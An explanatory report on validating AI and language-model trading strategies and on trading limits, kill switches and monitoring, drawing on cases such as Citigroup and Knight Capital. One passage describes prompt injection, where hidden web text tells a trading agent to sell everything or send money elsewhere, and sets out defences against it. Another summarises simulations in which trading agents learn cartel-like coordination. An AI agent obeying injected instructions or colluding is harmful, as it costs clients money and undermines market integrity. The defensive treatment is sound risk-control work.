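| Economic dates | A recession | Months later, sometimes more than a year | Misses crises that happen outside recessions |
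| Volatility bands | Days when expected volatility is in the top third of the past year | The same day | Treats all kinds of turbulence alike |
| Statistical clustering | Months that resemble one another in volatility, returns and correlations | The same month, if the program sees only past data | The groups depend on its settings and may be hard to interpret |

The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body, dates US recessions. It announced in June 2020 that the economy had peaked in February, but did not announce until July 2021 that the recession had ended in April 2020. By its dates, 2022 was part of an expansion, so a fund that held out only recessions for testing would not have tested its model on that year, when stocks and bonds fell together.

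*RegimeFolio* (2025) sorts each day into one of three volatility bands by comparing the VIX, an index of the stock-market volatility implied by option prices, with its values over the previous 252 trading days. The labels use only data available at the time. But they are relative, so a high VIX may count as normal after a year of turmoil. The method also puts very roughly a third of days in the top band whatever the market conditions, so the fund cannot use it to measure how common severe stress is.

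Clustering programs group similar months without anyone defining the groups first. One common type, the hidden Markov model, assumes that the market switches between a few unobserved states and estimates the probability of each state in each month. If the program processes all ten years at once, it uses data from April 2020 to classify March 2020. To avoid this, the validator should rerun the program for each month using only the data available by then, and keep the label that run gives to that month.

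Labels made with hindsight do the most harm when the strategy uses them, for instance by moving to cash in stressed months. With perfect labels, the example fund would skip all 24 stressed months and earn 1.2% in each of the other 96, or 11.5% a year. If it instead recognises the start and end of each stressed period three months late, it stays invested for six stressed months and holds cash for six calm ones, which reduces the return to 10.4%. Never moving to cash earns 10.0%. Hindsight therefore makes the switching rule look worth 1.6 percentage points a year when it is worth about 0.4, before the cost of selling and rebuying the whole portfolio.

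Developers can also make a result look better than it is by trying several definitions of a regime and keeping the one under which the worst regime looks mildest. *RegimeFolio* compared three ways of setting its regime bands, partly by the Sharpe ratio each produced. That may be a reasonable way to design a strategy, but a validator who chose labels this way would be selecting the test by its results.

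### Past crises, invented scenarios and synthetic data

A historical stress test runs a locked version of the model through a past crisis, such as 2008 or March 2020. Its advantage is that the prices are real, so shares, bonds and trading costs move together as they did at the time. Some inputs, such as satellite images, may not exist for older crises, which limits how far back the test can go. The list of shares can also reflect hindsight, because companies that are large today are often those that did well in earlier crises. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that 56 of today's large US companies, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, while an S&P 500 fund returned 17.2%.

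Language models may also have memorized the crisis from their training data. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, no data and asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its ranking of these movements correlated at 0.69 with the true ranking. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, too low to rule out chance.

The 2020 results of Renaissance Technologies suggest that each of a firm's models needs its own replay. Institutional Investor reported that the firm's Medallion fund, which mainly serves its own employees, gained about 76% that year, while its largest fund for outside investors lost about a fifth. Renaissance told clients it was not surprised that models trained on historical data behaved abnormally in an abnormal year. Medallion holds its positions for much shorter periods, which may explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot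 check because Renaissance keeps its models secret.

Invented scenarios cover events that have not happened. The example fund could simulate an economy reopening after a shutdown by setting every company's profit surprise to 60%. The model's forecasts would be useless as predictions, but the resulting orders would show whether the optimiser puts the whole fund into ten shares or triples its trading. These tests do not measure how likely an event is, and they only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

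Scenarios can test people as well as software. Members of the AI Consortium, a British forum run by the Bank of England and the FCA, warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, in which participants act out a simulated crisis (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The example fund could test its manager with a morning of false prices and a queue of 200 unusual orders.

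Synthetic data are artificial prices and inputs that a program can generate in any quantity. The validator knows what relations the data contain, so can use them to test how a model reacts to a particular change. Suppose the validator reverses the link between profits and returns in the example fund's data, so that a 10% profit surprise precedes a return 0.5% below the market's instead of 1% above it. If the model gives equal weight to the last 60 months, it will keep buying after good profits for about 40 months, until the new observations outweigh the old. The fund refits the model every month, but that does little to shorten the delay.

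Wang tests whether information from later dates leaks into what a model receives. The test replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks that everything the model received up to that day stays identical. When the chosen days were the model's decision days, the test caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. When the days were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

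Synthetic data can contain only behaviour that their maker put in or a program copied from real markets. A generator trained on prices from 2000 to 2021 would rarely produce a year like 2022.

### Language-model strategies over twenty years

Many published trading systems based on language models have been tested on only one short period. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list several tested over less than a year on fewer than ten shares. They built a testing framework, FINSABER, that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock exchange.

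Li and colleagues tested two systems, FinMem and FinAgent, using GPT-4o and its smaller version. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares over six months from October 2022. For the same period, Li and colleagues obtained 0.93 with the smaller model and 0.40 with the larger one. Over the full two decades, on randomly chosen members of the S&P 500, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent gained 4.5%, while buying and holding the shares gained 6.7%.

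FinAgent did better on shares that had recently risen, where it gained 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buying and holding. But its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding. Li and colleagues found no statistically reliable alpha for either system in the two groups of shares where they reported it. The language models may have memorised some data from these years, which should have improved their results.

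They also sorted the results by the S&P 500's calendar-year return, counting gains of at least 20% as rising markets and losses of at least 20% as falling ones.

| Average Sharpe ratio | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the systems are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall. They also write that FinAgent lost half as much as buying and holding in falling markets, but this contradicts their own figures.

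The way they label years weakens the second half of that conclusion. By the stated rule, 2008 seems to be the only falling year in the period. The market lost just under 20% in 2022, so that year counts as neither rising nor falling. The same is true of 2020, because the index recovered by December from a crash that had taken a third of its value. The results for falling years therefore describe how the systems behaved in one crisis. The labels also depend on returns that are known only once the year ends, but this matters less because the systems did not use the labels to trade.

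### Tests on live markets

A live test uses market data that a language model cannot have seen in training. Most public results from these tests are poor. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 gave eight models $10,000 each for each of four two-week contests in US technology shares. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. One contest involved heavy borrowing, which would have magnified the losses. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas and found that the median model made money in only two.

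*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another arena, which has traded US shares with simulated money since November 2025. The paper reports that models with excellent financial knowledge often failed to use it when trading. Public contests may make language models look worse than they are, because a firm with a profitable trading agent has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The contestants also lack the private data and low trading costs of a large hedge fund.

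In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with better results. They gave 13 models simulated accounts to trade ten shares listed on a Chinese technology board at current prices from March to June 2026. Returns ranged from −3.6% to 10.8%, while holding all ten shares in equal amounts returned 1.7%. Luck could easily explain this range. Over the same 82 trading days, the best and worst of twelve unskilled accounts with independent returns and an annual volatility of just 8% would end about 15 percentage points apart on average.

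Liu and colleagues also audited the models' reasons for trading. They found at least one gap at 73% of the points where a model traded, a figure that includes cases they could not verify. In one type of gap, a model cited revenue growth but ignored a large loss reported in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return but had gaps at 68% of its trading points, so the fund's chief investment officer would have reason to worry about such a model even after a good quarter.

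Rankings by return also change quickly. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, ran five models for 30 days in April and May 2026 on US shares and cryptocurrencies, again with simulated money. In each set-up, they counted 19 to 29 swaps between pairs of models in the ranking by return, but at most eight in rankings of skills such as tool use. A short test can therefore provide some evidence of how an agent behaves, even if its returns are not very informative. For example, GPT-5.4 gained 5.7% in the set-up with explicit trading rules but passed the check on its mandatory rules only 68% of the time.

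Live tests have another drawback, which *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) describes as a reproducibility crisis. Nobody can rerun the market period that a live test covers, so next year's models cannot be tested live on this year's market. The same model may also trade very differently on a second attempt.

Wang's replay is a compromise. It runs six small and mid-size models through three periods, showing them each headline only after its publication time. Many of the runs also hide company names and dates:

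| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Average return of each model, lowest to highest | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Models' average share of money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

Wang's models lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that language-model systems are too aggressive in falling markets. The results may differ because FinMem and FinAgent traded single stocks every day, while Wang's models managed a whole portfolio once a week and received a summary of market risk with each decision. Both studies found that the models gained too little when markets rose.

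Recognizing a new market regime late was costly in the 2020 replay. On average, the models had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak and 14% at the March low. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had increased this to only 42%.

Wang found no statistically reliable alpha in any of the 91 runs, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. A single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to stand out from chance, so the average is more informative. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang is the preprint's only author, and the test leaves out the largest models on sale, so it provides little evidence of what those models could do.

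### When many firms hold the same positions

All these tests evaluate the model as if its owner were trading alone. Crowding, where many firms hold the same positions, can make a strategy much riskier even if the model has not changed, because the firms may all sell at once. This happened to quantitative stock funds in August 2007. A backtest includes only the crowding in the period it covers, and a fund cannot see its rivals' current positions.

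The example fund holds $1 million of shares in a small company, and $500,000 of the company's shares normally trade each day. If the fund limits its sales to a fifth of that volume, it needs ten days to sell its holding. If four other funds own the same amount and follow the same rule, the five together try to sell $500,000 a day, which equals the entire normal volume. They would need 50 days to sell everything if they kept their combined sales to a fifth of that volume.

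The price also falls. Wang's simulation includes the common rule of thumb that an order moves the price by the share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. At 3% volatility, the fund loses about 1.3%, or $13,400 on the whole holding, if it sells alone. If all five sell, each loses 3%, or $30,000. The real losses would be higher, because each day's sales would start at a price already lowered by the previous day's sales. The fund can include this effect in its stress tests by assuming that several rivals sell the same shares on the same days.

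Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate crowding with a simulation of two trading agents whose returns depend partly on a shared signal, such as the same news feed. The probability that both lose money in the same period is 39.2% in calm markets and 79.3% in stressed ones. They chose the simulation's settings to produce these figures, so the figures are not evidence of how often real funds lose together. They call any losing period a drawdown, however small the loss.

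Most of the increase in the probability of a joint loss comes from each agent's higher chance of losing money, rather than from crowding. Aldridge and Krawciw assume that each agent loses money in 60% of calm periods and 85% of stressed ones, and that the correlation between their returns rises from 0.21 to 0.81. If the correlation had stayed at 0.21, the probability of a joint loss would still have risen to about 73.5%, so the higher correlation adds only about six percentage points.

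Research suggests that trading programs can also learn to act together without sharing data. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025), in which agents with private information learned by trial and error. The agents came to earn cartel-like profits without communicating or being told to cooperate. They traded too little on what they knew, which made prices less informative and shares harder to trade. In a later study, similar agents sometimes learned to ride price bubbles together and sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable. If these results carry over to real markets, regulators could not detect this behaviour by searching the programs for an instruction to collude.

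There is less evidence from real trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All ran on the same language model and chose from the same 12 tokens, which are close to ideal conditions for crowding. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same deployment, describes its findings on herding as observational, so they cannot show whether the shared model caused the agents to trade alike.

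A single fund can prepare for crowding but cannot measure it. Members of the AI Consortium noted that related errors may spread slowly between firms and become visible only in comparisons across firms. They suggested that effective tests may have to involve several firms at once, which would require regulators' help.

### Few regimes, and an unknown next one

The main objection to out-of-regime validation is that history contains few market regimes, and the next one may not resemble any of them. At the end of 2021, a validator could have held out each year back to 2007 in turn and still not seen that a model relying on bonds to cushion stock losses was vulnerable to 2022, when stocks and bonds fell together.

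Past market regimes also give only rough estimates. With a monthly volatility of 2.9%, an average over 24 stressed months has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the example fund's true average monthly return in such periods could plausibly be anywhere from −1.8% to +0.5%. The data do support the claim that the model does worse in stressed months than in calm ones, since the gap is 1.85 points with a standard error of about 0.7. But both standard errors treat the 24 stressed months as independent when they come from only two crises, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

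For these reasons, the test is more useful for setting limits than for forecasting. If a model loses money in a regime that has already happened, the fund knows of at least one situation it must be able to survive. A pass is much weaker evidence and should not by itself justify larger positions.

In the worst held-out regime, the example fund lost 1.0% a month. If that lasted a year, the average loss would be 12%. With the usual volatility of 10%, the fund would have about a one-in-twenty chance of losing more than 28%, or $57 million. If its investors would tolerate a loss of only 15%, it should hold positions at about 53% of their normal size. Volatility tends to rise in a crisis, and if it doubled to 20%, the positions should be about a third of their normal size.

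Trading at 53% of full size all the time would cut the fund's expected gain in a normal mix of months from $19.9 million a year to about $10.5 million. The fund could instead trade at full size in calm markets and shrink its positions when stress begins, but it would have to notice the change in time. If it took three months to act in the worst regime, it would lose about $6 million on average in the meantime.

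## Setting trading limits and shut-off controls

If the example fund's model fails, the fund keeps losing money until someone notices and acts. Trading limits reduce the losses in the meantime. A hard limit blocks an order, while a soft limit produces a warning that the user can dismiss. A kill switch immediately stops a system's trading and cancels its open orders.

An order at the example fund meets its controls in this sequence:

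| Control | Invented setting | Who sets it | Who may change it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | 1,500 US shares, no derivatives | Chief investment officer | Chief investment officer and risk officer together | Send an order for a forbidden share |
| Order size and price | $2 million an order, $20 million a day, within 5% of the last price | Risk officer | Risk officer, until a fixed end date | Send orders just inside and just outside each bound |
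| Positions and leverage | 2% of the fund in one company, no borrowing | Risk officer | Fund's directors | Feed the check false holdings |
| Daily loss | 2% of the fund ($4 million) | Risk officer | Nobody during the trading day | Replay a day of falling prices |
| Drawdown | Between 10% and 20% | Fund's directors | Directors, but not during a drawdown | Replay a past crisis |
| Kill switch | Stops everything | Risk officer | Any of three named people may use it, two must agree to restart | Cancel small live orders every quarter |

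The portfolio manager is not in the fourth column because she would be the most tempted to raise a limit when it blocked a trade she wanted. The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), lets a firm release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it.

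### Instruments, order size and price

The first check compares the order with the list of permitted shares. It stops a model that confuses two ticker symbols from buying a fund or a foreign share by mistake. It also enforces temporary bans on trading a company's shares, for example when an employee has learned confidential information about the company.

Size and price checks catch orders that are legal but probably wrong. Suppose the manager wants $500,000 of a $50 share but enters 500,000 as the number of shares. The order is worth $25 million, and the software rejects it. The fund also needs a limit on total daily trading, because a faulty program could send a hundred $1 million orders that each pass the checks. The daily limit of $20 million is two and a half times the usual daily trading of $8 million. Sales that reduce risk need a separate, higher limit, because at $20 million a day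 the fund would need ten days to sell its portfolio in an emergency.

Citigroup's London trading firm had hard limits on single orders in 2022 but none on their combined value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million on 2 May, a British bank holiday. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of an index instead of the field for dollars, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of the index. As a result, the only total the trader checked was −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale.

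At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, but a second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

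Later controls suspended most of the remaining orders, and the execution algorithm spread the rest over the day. Citigroup had still sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10, when the trader cancelled the basket. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

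The firm's monitoring did not help. According to the FCA, one team was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the error first, by looking at a separate risk system.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one of $4 billion 11 days after the incident. That limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a tenfold error would still produce only a warning. A firm has to set hard limits close to its normal trade sizes to stop ordinary mistakes as well as extreme ones.

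Limits can also become too loose over time. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far from the price at the start of the order. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. The example fund avoids this by giving every temporary change an end date, after which the software restores the old limit.

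The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, without following a trade from one system to the next. The example fund should send a deliberately wrong basket through a copy of the whole chain of systems, once with a price feed disconnected.

### Positions and leverage

A position limit must cover open orders as well as shares the fund already owns. The example fund may hold at most $4 million in one company. If it owns $3 million of the retailer and has two purchases of $800,000 waiting, either purchase alone would stay within the limit, but together they would take the holding to $4.6 million. RTS 6 therefore requires a firm to include every order in its calculations as soon as it sends the order.

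Market movements can push a fund past a limit without any new order. If a holding exceeds its limit because the share price has doubled, the software should block further purchases but need not force a sale. Leverage is more dangerous because it rises when prices fall. A fund with $200 million of its own money and $400 million of shares has a leverage of 2. After a 10% fall, it has $360 million of shares and $160 million of its own money, so its leverage is 2.25. A fund that borrows needs a leverage limit well below what its banks allow, so that it can reduce its positions before the banks make a margin call. Situational Awareness, whose leverage reportedly reached 4, left itself little room to do this.

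### Daily losses and drawdowns

A daily loss limit guards against sudden faults. If the example fund loses 2% in a day, the software blocks new orders for the rest of the day, except those that reduce risk, and someone looks for the cause before trading resumes. On a typical day the fund's value moves by about 0.63%, or $1.26 million. If returns followed a bell curve, ordinary volatility would cause a 2% loss about once in five years, but extreme days are more common than the curve implies, so it would happen more often. The limit should use prices from two sources, because an error in one could trigger it. For example, if one feed recorded a two-for-one share split as a 50% fall in a $3 million holding, it would show a false loss of $1.5 million.

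A model that loses 0.1% a day would never reach the daily limit, but it would lose about 10% in 100 days. A drawdown limit catches slow losses like this by stopping the model when the fund falls too far below its highest value. A tight drawdown limit stops a bad model early, but it often stops a good one too.

We can calculate how often this happens if we assume that the fund's value follows a random walk with constant drift. This means that daily returns are independent and that their average and volatility never change. Ignoring compounding and the interest on cash, the average number of years before the first breach is

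*T* = (e^(2*Sk*) − 1 − 2*Sk*) / (2*S*²),

where *S* is the true Sharpe ratio and *k* is the drawdown limit divided by the annual volatility. If *S* is zero, *T* equals *k*². With a limit of 10% and a volatility of 10%, *k* is 1. A Sharpe ratio of 1.0 then gives (7.39 − 1 − 2) / 2, or 2.2 years.

| Drawdown limit | Average time to breach, Sharpe ratio 1.0 | Average time to breach, Sharpe ratio 0 | Chance of a breach within three years, Sharpe ratio 1.0 | Chance of a breach within three years, Sharpe ratio 0 |
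|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 75% | 97% |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.3 years | 29% | 75% |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years | 9% | 50% |

A breach of the 10% limit is weak evidence about a model's quality, because three-quarters of good models would breach it within three years. The 20% limit separates good models from worthless ones much better, but a worthless model would run for four years on average before reaching it.

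If each breach stopped trading for three months, the 10% limit would make a good model lose about a tenth of its trading time, or $2 million a year in expected gains. The 20% limit would cost only about $200,000 a year, but it gives less protection against a model that has begun to lose money. In the worst regime of the out-of-regime test, the fund lost an average of 1.0% a month. At that rate it would breach the 10% limit after about six months on average and the 20% limit after about 16. The regime lasted only ten months, so the 20% limit would probably not have stopped the model before the regime ended.

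If volatility doubled to 20% while the average return stayed the same, a good model would breach the 10% limit after less than four months on average. So a breach in a turbulent market may reflect the market more than the model. The formula assumes that the fund checks its value continuously. With one check a day, breaches come somewhat later, and the loss has usually passed the limit by the time the software acts. A fund whose clients would leave after a 15% loss should therefore set its limit below 15%.

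### Selling everything, selling in stages or buying nothing new

In the random-walk calculation, a fund that sells when it hits its drawdown limit loses the gains it would have expected from then on, plus the cost of trading. If selling in a hurry and buying back later each cost 0.5%, the example fund would pay about $2 million in total. A common objection is that drawdown limits lock in losses by forcing a fund to sell after prices have fallen, but this is not quite right here, because past losses have no effect on future returns in the calculation.

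The objection is stronger when other funds' forced sales caused the loss, since prices may recover once those sales end. Some shares recovered soon after Situational Awareness sold them. The objection is weaker when the model itself has failed, because its forecasts are then no good reason to expect a recovery. The fund may not know which is happening, and if it has borrowed money, it may be unable to wait.

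A fund can instead reduce its positions in stages. Suppose the example fund halves its positions whenever its drawdown is above 5% and stops completely at 10%. Under the same assumptions, a good model lasts 5.3 years on average before the complete stop, instead of 2.2, and a worthless model lasts about 1.8 years instead of one.

However, the good model would spend about 41% of that time at half size, which cuts its expected gain from $20 million to about $15.9 million a year. With a three-month stop after each breach, staged reduction would earn about $15.1 million a year and a simple 10% limit about $18 million, before trading costs. Staging earns more only if a complete stop would keep the fund out of the market for more than about 14 months, as might happen if clients withdrew their money. The fund should wait until the drawdown has shrunk to, say, 3% before restoring full size, or it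 would keep buying and selling whenever the drawdown crossed 5%.

The fund could instead stop opening new positions and keep selling existing ones at its usual pace. It normally trades $40 million a week. If half of that is sales, the portfolio shrinks by about $20 million a week, at ordinary trading costs. This is a reasonable response to doubts about the model's forecasts, but it is too slow for a fund close to a margin call, because 90% of the portfolio remains after a week.

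### The kill switch and Knight Capital

A kill switch is for cases where waiting even a few minutes is dangerous, usually because of a software fault. It has to cancel orders at the broker as well as inside the firm, and it must block new ones, or a faulty program will send them again. It does not sell the shares the fund already owns, so someone still has to decide what to do with those.

In 2012, a fault that took about 45 minutes to stop cost Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock brokers, more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the market. A technician missed one, and no second person checked the work. That server still held a function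 that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter of completed trades that determined when the function should stop.

On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function. It sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back.

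From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any software that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned, and no instructions for staff on when to disconnect it. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

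A kill switch alone might not have saved Knight, because someone would still have needed the authority and confidence to use it before knowing the cause. The example fund's written procedure should therefore let any of the three named people stop trading based on what they can see, such as an unexplained position above a certain size. An unnecessary stop usually costs little. If the fund's normal gains arrived evenly, losing a whole day of trading would cost it about $80,000.

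The quarterly drill should take place with one of the three people absent and measure the time between the decision to stop trading and the last confirmed order cancellation. Restarting needs more care than stopping, so two people must first confirm that the fault is gone and that the fund's records of its positions match the broker's.

### Why limits must sit outside the model

The portfolio optimiser has its own position limits, but a fault that corrupts the optimiser can defeat them. If the fund's database lost the record of its $3 million holding in the retailer, the optimiser would buy the same amount again while appearing to respect the 2% limit. A separate check that uses the broker's records would block the purchase.

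An optimiser also searches for the most profitable portfolio its rules permit, including ones the rules' writers did not foresee. If a rule limits each listed share to 2%, the optimiser may put 2% in each of a company's two share classes. A risk officer independent of the developers is more likely to define the limit by company.

A third reason is that the example fund refits its model every month, which could accidentally change any limits inside it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, suggests in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that firms consider retesting a trading algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component, or after changing a threshold or the logic of a kill switch. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

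The separate check can fail too, so it should reject orders when it lacks the data to judge them. At Citigroup, the only warning about the basket's total was that the software could not find the value, and the trader was able to dismiss it.

### Extra controls for AI agents

Order checks cover only trades, but an AI agent may also read web pages, run code and use any account it has credentials for. A web page could contain hidden text telling the agent to sell everything or send money elsewhere. The firm should assume that the agent will sometimes follow such instructions, and should limit the damage it can do if it does.

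Narrow permissions are the first safeguard. The example fund could let an agent read research and submit orders for one account, but not transfer money, change limits or delete records. The agent should have its own credentials, so the kill switch can revoke them without stopping the rest of the fund.

A spending cap should apply to the agent's total over a period as well as to each order. With only a cap of $50,000 an order, an agent could spend $5 million in a hundred orders. Adding a daily cap of $500,000 would stop it after ten. The cap should include other costs, such as data the agent buys.

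An approval gate pauses the agent until a person agrees to an action. Each approval should cover one exact order, specifying the stock, quantity, maximum price and expiry time, and any change should require a new approval. Software outside the agent should display these details, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The Citigroup trader relied on one wrong figure, although other fields on the screen showed the correct value, and also received 711 warnings. A reviewer needs instead to see the order's total in dollars and how it compares with a normal order.

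The firm should test each control by instructing the agent to break it. If the agent refuses, the tester still has to send the forbidden request directly to confirm that the software blocks it, because the agent might comply when given a different prompt or run on a new version of the model.

### Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers and dealers with direct access to US markets to have controls to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the controls must be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Each firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must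 certify that they comply with the rule.

Knight was the first firm to face SEC enforcement under the rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The rule had first taken effect in July 2011, about a year before the incident. Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked, so the reviewers did not ask what would happen if the order system itself failed.

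The example fund is not a broker, so it meets this rule through its broker's checks, which mainly protect the broker. If the broker allowed the fund to trade $100 million a day, a fault could put half the fund into the wrong shares before the broker's software blocked anything. The fund therefore needs its own, tighter limits.

Brokers' checks also have gaps. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 findings, describes firms that left some order types out of their price controls or set unreasonable capital thresholds. Others relied on outside suppliers' tools without understanding how they worked. An earlier edition found weak procedures for changing thresholds during the trading day and for approving those changes.

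RTS 6 requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to set limits before using an algorithm. These limits cover the algorithm's orders and positions, and the number of instruments and markets it trades. The firm also needs a kill switch and must be able to tell which algorithm and trader are responsible for each order. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. At least once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

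The system must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it disabled until a designated person switches it back on. This requirement addresses almost exactly what happened at Knight.

Human approval does not exempt a firm from RTS 6. ESMA explains that trading still counts as algorithmic if a person authorises each order but software has chosen its timing, price or quantity. If the example fund were a European investment firm, RTS 6 would cover it even if its manager approved all 400 weekly orders. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

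Recent reviews of how firms apply RTS 6 differ in tone. ESMA concluded from a 2024 joint exercise with national regulators that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined. These were specialist trading firms, whose business depends on their algorithms and which probably invest more in controls than most. Even so, some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for their controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required two firms to attest that they would make improvements.

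## Watching a live model for signs of regime change

Loss and drawdown limits take effect only after the fund has lost money. To catch a failing model earlier, the fund has to monitor other measurements and decide how many false alarms it will accept in return for a faster warning.

### Why returns warn too late

Suppose the fund estimates a model's Sharpe ratio from *T* years of returns. If the returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√*T*. A model with no skill then has a 5% chance of scoring above 1.645/√*T*. A model with a true ratio of 1.0 has an 80% chance of scoring above 1 − 0.842/√*T*. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference), the two values must be equal:

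1.645/√*T* = 1 − 0.842/√*T*

This gives √*T* = 2.487, so *T* is 6.2 years. Detecting that a live model's ratio has fallen from 1.0 to zero takes just as long, and over that time the fall would cost the fund $124 million in expected gains. Checking returns daily instead of monthly improves the estimate of volatility but barely helps detect the fall, because the precision of the average return depends on the length of the record.

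A model that loses money is easier to detect. In the worst regime of the out-of-regime test, the example fund lost 1.0% a month, a Sharpe ratio of −1.2. The gap from 1.0 is 2.2. Detection time is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about 15 months, but that regime lasted only ten months.

### What the fund can watch sooner

Some measurements change much more than returns do, relative to their usual variation. If a quantity's average shifts by *d* and its standard deviation is *s*, the same test needs (2.487 × *s*/*d*)² observations. The table applies this formula to invented changes at the example fund, with the standard adjustments for correlations and for the size of errors.

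| What the fund watches | Change | Observations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average profit surprise rises by 0.2 standard deviations | 155 company reports | Days in the reporting season, weeks outside it |
| Size of forecast errors | Typical daily error doubles | 7 daily errors | A week and a half |
| Relation between assets | Stock-bond correlation goes from −0.11 to +0.52, as in 2022 | 16 daily returns | Three weeks |
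| Trading costs | Average rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of an order, with a standard deviation of 0.5% | 155 orders | Two days |
| Turnover | Weekly trading rises from $40 million to $60 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million | One weekly total | A week |
| Disagreement between models | Correlation with a challenger's forecasts falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 24 forecasts | One day |

A challenger model is a candidate version that runs beside the live model without trading. The times are optimistic because orders and forecasts made on the same day share the same market news, so they aren't independent.

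Forecast accuracy is a surprising exception, because tracking it is faster than tracking profit only if the fund also scores forecasts for shares it did not trade. The model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns, and distinguishing that from zero takes about 2,470 independent bets. At 400 bets a year, that is again 6.2 years.

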